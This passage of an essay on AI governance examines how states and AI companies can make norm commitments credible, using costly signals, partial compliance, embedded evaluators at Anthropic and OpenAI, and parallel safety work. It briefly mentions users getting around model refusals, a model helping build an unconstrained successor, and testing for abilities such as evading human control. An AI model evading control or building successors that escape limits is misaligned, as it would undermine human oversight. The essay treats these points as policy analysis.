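An invented example based on the model shows why the timing matters. Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A rival that feels threatened will start a war in which each side loses 30. If the aggressive government loses 20 in reputation by breaking a public pledge, it still gains 80 overall. The pledge would restrain it only if the loss in reputation were at least 100.

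Spending 20 on safety research in advance does even less, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. It also doesn't distinguish restrained governments from aggressive ones. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 130 because it would also gain the chance to dominate.

An insincere promoter of an AI slowdown is in a similar position. If it wants its rivals to slow down so that it can pull ahead, it may gain more from their trust than a sincere promoter would, and it will match whatever a sincere promoter spends on research and conferences. An actual slowdown is harder for it to imitate, because slowing down gives up the lead it wants. The problem is milder with testing, since a government gains little by tricking others into testing their models.

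### More power and new governments

AI may make a state far stronger between the time it makes a promise and the time it has to keep it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Losing a sum of money that would hurt today could be trivial to a country with a much larger economy, and a state that no longer needs other countries has less reason to fear their anger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either. This is a serious problem for a pledge to slow down once a country's lead has grown. It matters less for incident reporting, because other governments can keep checking whether useful reports arrive and stop sending their own if they don't.

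The type shift problem is that governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. The American declaration on military AI depends on whichever administration is in office, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate. Patell and Guest suggest building promises into institutions, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Likewise, a law on model testing would survive an election better than a promise in a minister's speech, although a later legislature could repeal it.

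A promoter doesn't have to be completely convincing. Patell and Guest point out that real adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all, so modest reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. The reassurance also needs to last only until the adversaries catch up or gain some other advantage. Similarly, a state that will slow down if it thinks the promoter is more than 50% likely to do the same doesn't need to be certain.

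### Removing the option altogether

A state could also try to make breaking its promise impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If the United States built only AI systems that could not design new superweapons, or that refused to even when officials ordered it, its rivals would not have to guess at its intentions.

Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee. Users still find ways around models' refusals. A rival would have to check every model it knew about and rule out secret ones. A system that met the guarantee might still contribute to research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could prevent this by making the limits persist from each model to the next, but they may need to change a model's goals to correct a dangerous mistake.

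Destroying chemical weapons came closer to ruling out their future use because inspectors could watch the stockpiles shrink. A state promoting AI norms will usually have to rely on weaker assurances.

### Campaigners with solar panels

Someone who says that a wild mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing after eating one. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested this idea on a campaign for solar panels in Connecticut in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018). Each town had a volunteer organiser, and about two-thirds of them had not installed panels through the programme themselves.

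In the published analysis of 58 towns, organisers who had installed panels recruited 62.8% more residents than those who had not. A near-final draft, which covered 56 towns, put the difference at 38%, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Keener organisers might have been more likely both to install panels and to recruit well. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of installing by using the suitability of each organiser's roof, which has little to do with enthusiasm, and still found an effect.

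In later online experiments, participants read an organiser's appeal and rated how likely they would be to install solar panels, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.06 if the organiser had installed panels and 3.97 if not.

A further experiment with 399 people separated what the organiser did from what he believed. Participants read a scenario in which they overheard him giving his real opinion of solar power in confidence. An organiser who believed in it but had not installed panels scored 4.89, while one who had installed them without believing in them scored 2.46. Installing panels therefore persuaded people mainly by showing that the organiser thought they were worthwhile, so imitation is a less likely explanation for the campaign's results than it first appears.

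These findings apply better to some AI norms than to others. An action reveals a belief when it benefits people who hold the belief and harms people who don't. Guarding models against theft meets this condition, but slowing AI development unilaterally doesn't, because even a government that is terrified of AI may end up worse off.

Unlike states, households choosing solar panels also have no military rivals, so the size of the effect in Connecticut doesn't indicate how much a state would gain by following its own norm.

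A promoter that cannot or will not fully follow its own norm has at least five ways to become more believable. It can narrow the norm to what it already does, state its exemptions openly, start by complying in part, accept outside inspection, or let other states lead.

### Asking for less

A promoter can avoid changing its conduct by narrowing the norm to what it already does, but the norm then covers less. The United States could ask other governments to arrange testing with their own developers, as it has with five American companies, and say nothing about the speed of development. That would remove the inconsistency and most of the doubt about American sincerity and standing. It would also give other governments a working practice to copy.

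A state that asks others only for what it already does will not persuade them if those requests simply suit its interests. As Jon Elster observed, a principle that fits the speaker's interests too perfectly is unconvincing. The American pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests was easy for the United States to keep, and it persuaded none of the other three countries that had carried out such tests. If every leading state asked only for what it already did, none would ask for a slowdown in AI development.

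### Stating exemptions openly

Admitting an exemption addresses the suspicion that the promoter is deceiving its audience, though it is somewhat embarrassing and gives other countries an argument for claiming the same exemption. In the psychological experiments described earlier, people rated hypocrites who had admitted their own lapses no worse than other wrongdoers. The solar experiment also showed that an advocate who does not follow his own advice can still persuade people who know that he believes it.

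Governments will find it hard to reproduce that second result. The participants learned the organiser's opinion from a private remark, which was convincing because he was not trying to persuade anyone. A minister who publicly declares sincere concern is trying to persuade people, so the statement is less convincing. Leaked papers showing that ministers were privately alarmed about AI might be more convincing.

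Openness also does not remove unequal treatment, and it gives a rival no reason to expect compliance later. Admitting the inconsistency, even with a promise of reform, clearly won back support in only one of Chow and Levin's two stories. An exemption is easier to defend if the government explains it and sets a date to review it.

### Complying first in part

A promoter can follow part of its norm before others do. In doing so it gives up some real advantage and eases doubts about whether it will ever comply in full. How much it eases them depends on which part it chooses.

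Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the promoter will slow down, and the rival will slow down only if it puts that chance above 50%. The promoter then takes a first step that 80% of promoters who meant to slow down would take, but only 40% of those who did not. The rival's estimate rises to 57%, so it slows down too. If the step requires so little that the figures are 90% and 80%, the estimate rises only to 43% and the rival keeps racing.

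Anthropic's six-week training delay probably lies between these cases, since the company gave something up but also served its own security. President Bush's concession on chemical weapons was different because it took away other countries' excuse for keeping a reserve.

A first step can also go too far. A promoter that loses its lead by going first may reverse course, which would give rivals evidence that restraint doesn't last. It can limit this risk by announcing what further steps it will take if others match the first, and when that offer expires.

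### Inspectors inside the AI companies

Outside inspection addresses doubts about whether the promoter does what it says. The promoter has to expose its secrets and give up some control over bad news. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies. They had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them.

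Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) ("Anthropic gives an outside AI watchdog employee-like access to address AI risks").

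OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The arrangements differ in what the evaluators may publish.

| Evaluator | Company | Scale | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
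| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The group's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn nothing about internal-only models, which Apollo Research considers a major source of risk.

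Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. A company that promises inspection and delivers less creates a new inconsistency, although OpenAI could still correct this one in a later phase.

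Anthropic's terms are more generous, but outsiders must still rely on trust. The company said in October that it could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access") that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

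Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covering any non-public information. The assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

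Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for METR's full report on Anthropic. Pip White of Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Parliament cannot see the evidence about one of the leading developers, even though Britain wants to lead the world on AI safety.

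In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has since published at least one unflattering finding. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly, but it does not address the objection about authority. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot set its examiners' terms or dismiss them.

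Inspection would be more convincing if a law guaranteed it and if someone outside both the company and the evaluator could see the redacted evidence in confidence. Even then, foreign governments might not trust inspectors from the promoter's own country, and evaluators inside a company learn little about how an army uses the company's models.

### Letting other states lead

A leading power can leave the promotion to countries with less to gain. This answers the suspicion that the norm is meant to hold back rivals, because a country without frontier developers cannot be racing to build frontier models. But the leading power gives up control over the text. In the landmine negotiations, for example, other countries refused the exception that the United States wanted for Korea.

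The approach works best when the norm is useful without the leading powers. Canada and Norway could promote a landmine ban that protected farmers in many countries even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. The military AI summits, by contrast, lost support at the third summit, when neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. A norm of slowing AI development would depend even more on those two countries.

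Other states can help enforce and verify a leading power's promises, which it cannot credibly do itself. This would make those promises more believable than urging the leading power to keep them would. Patell and Guest's plan to hold AI chips as security needs a host country that the United States does not control. The host would have to be willing to seize the chips and able to act before a much stronger country took them back. Smaller states could also supply inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing might accept.

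### Safety in parallel

The United States and China may be unwilling to accept inspectors or follow another country's lead. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which requires neither. He wants each government to reduce AI risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He treats binding agreements as a bonus.

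Officials and researchers would meet to share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control, and warnings about new threats. Some of these methods could also help a rival build more capable models. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. He also wants Washington to learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

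None of this depends on believing the other side's promises. Sheehan argues that experts can often tell from a conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is harder to fake than concern, but they can't tell whether it will act. He would also keep chip controls out of the talks, because he doubts that a government would do safety work well if it did the work only as a concession in a trade.

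This approach strengthens a state's own reasons to comply and lowers the cost of complying, so the promoter's conduct matters less under the earlier compliance rule. In the example used there, testing was worth 3 to a state acting alone but cost 4. If shared methods cut the cost to 2.5, the state would test whatever the promoter did.

A state that slowed down alone gained only 1 and again lost 4, and better tests would do little to close that gap. They could even widen it by making each government more confident that it can race safely. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.
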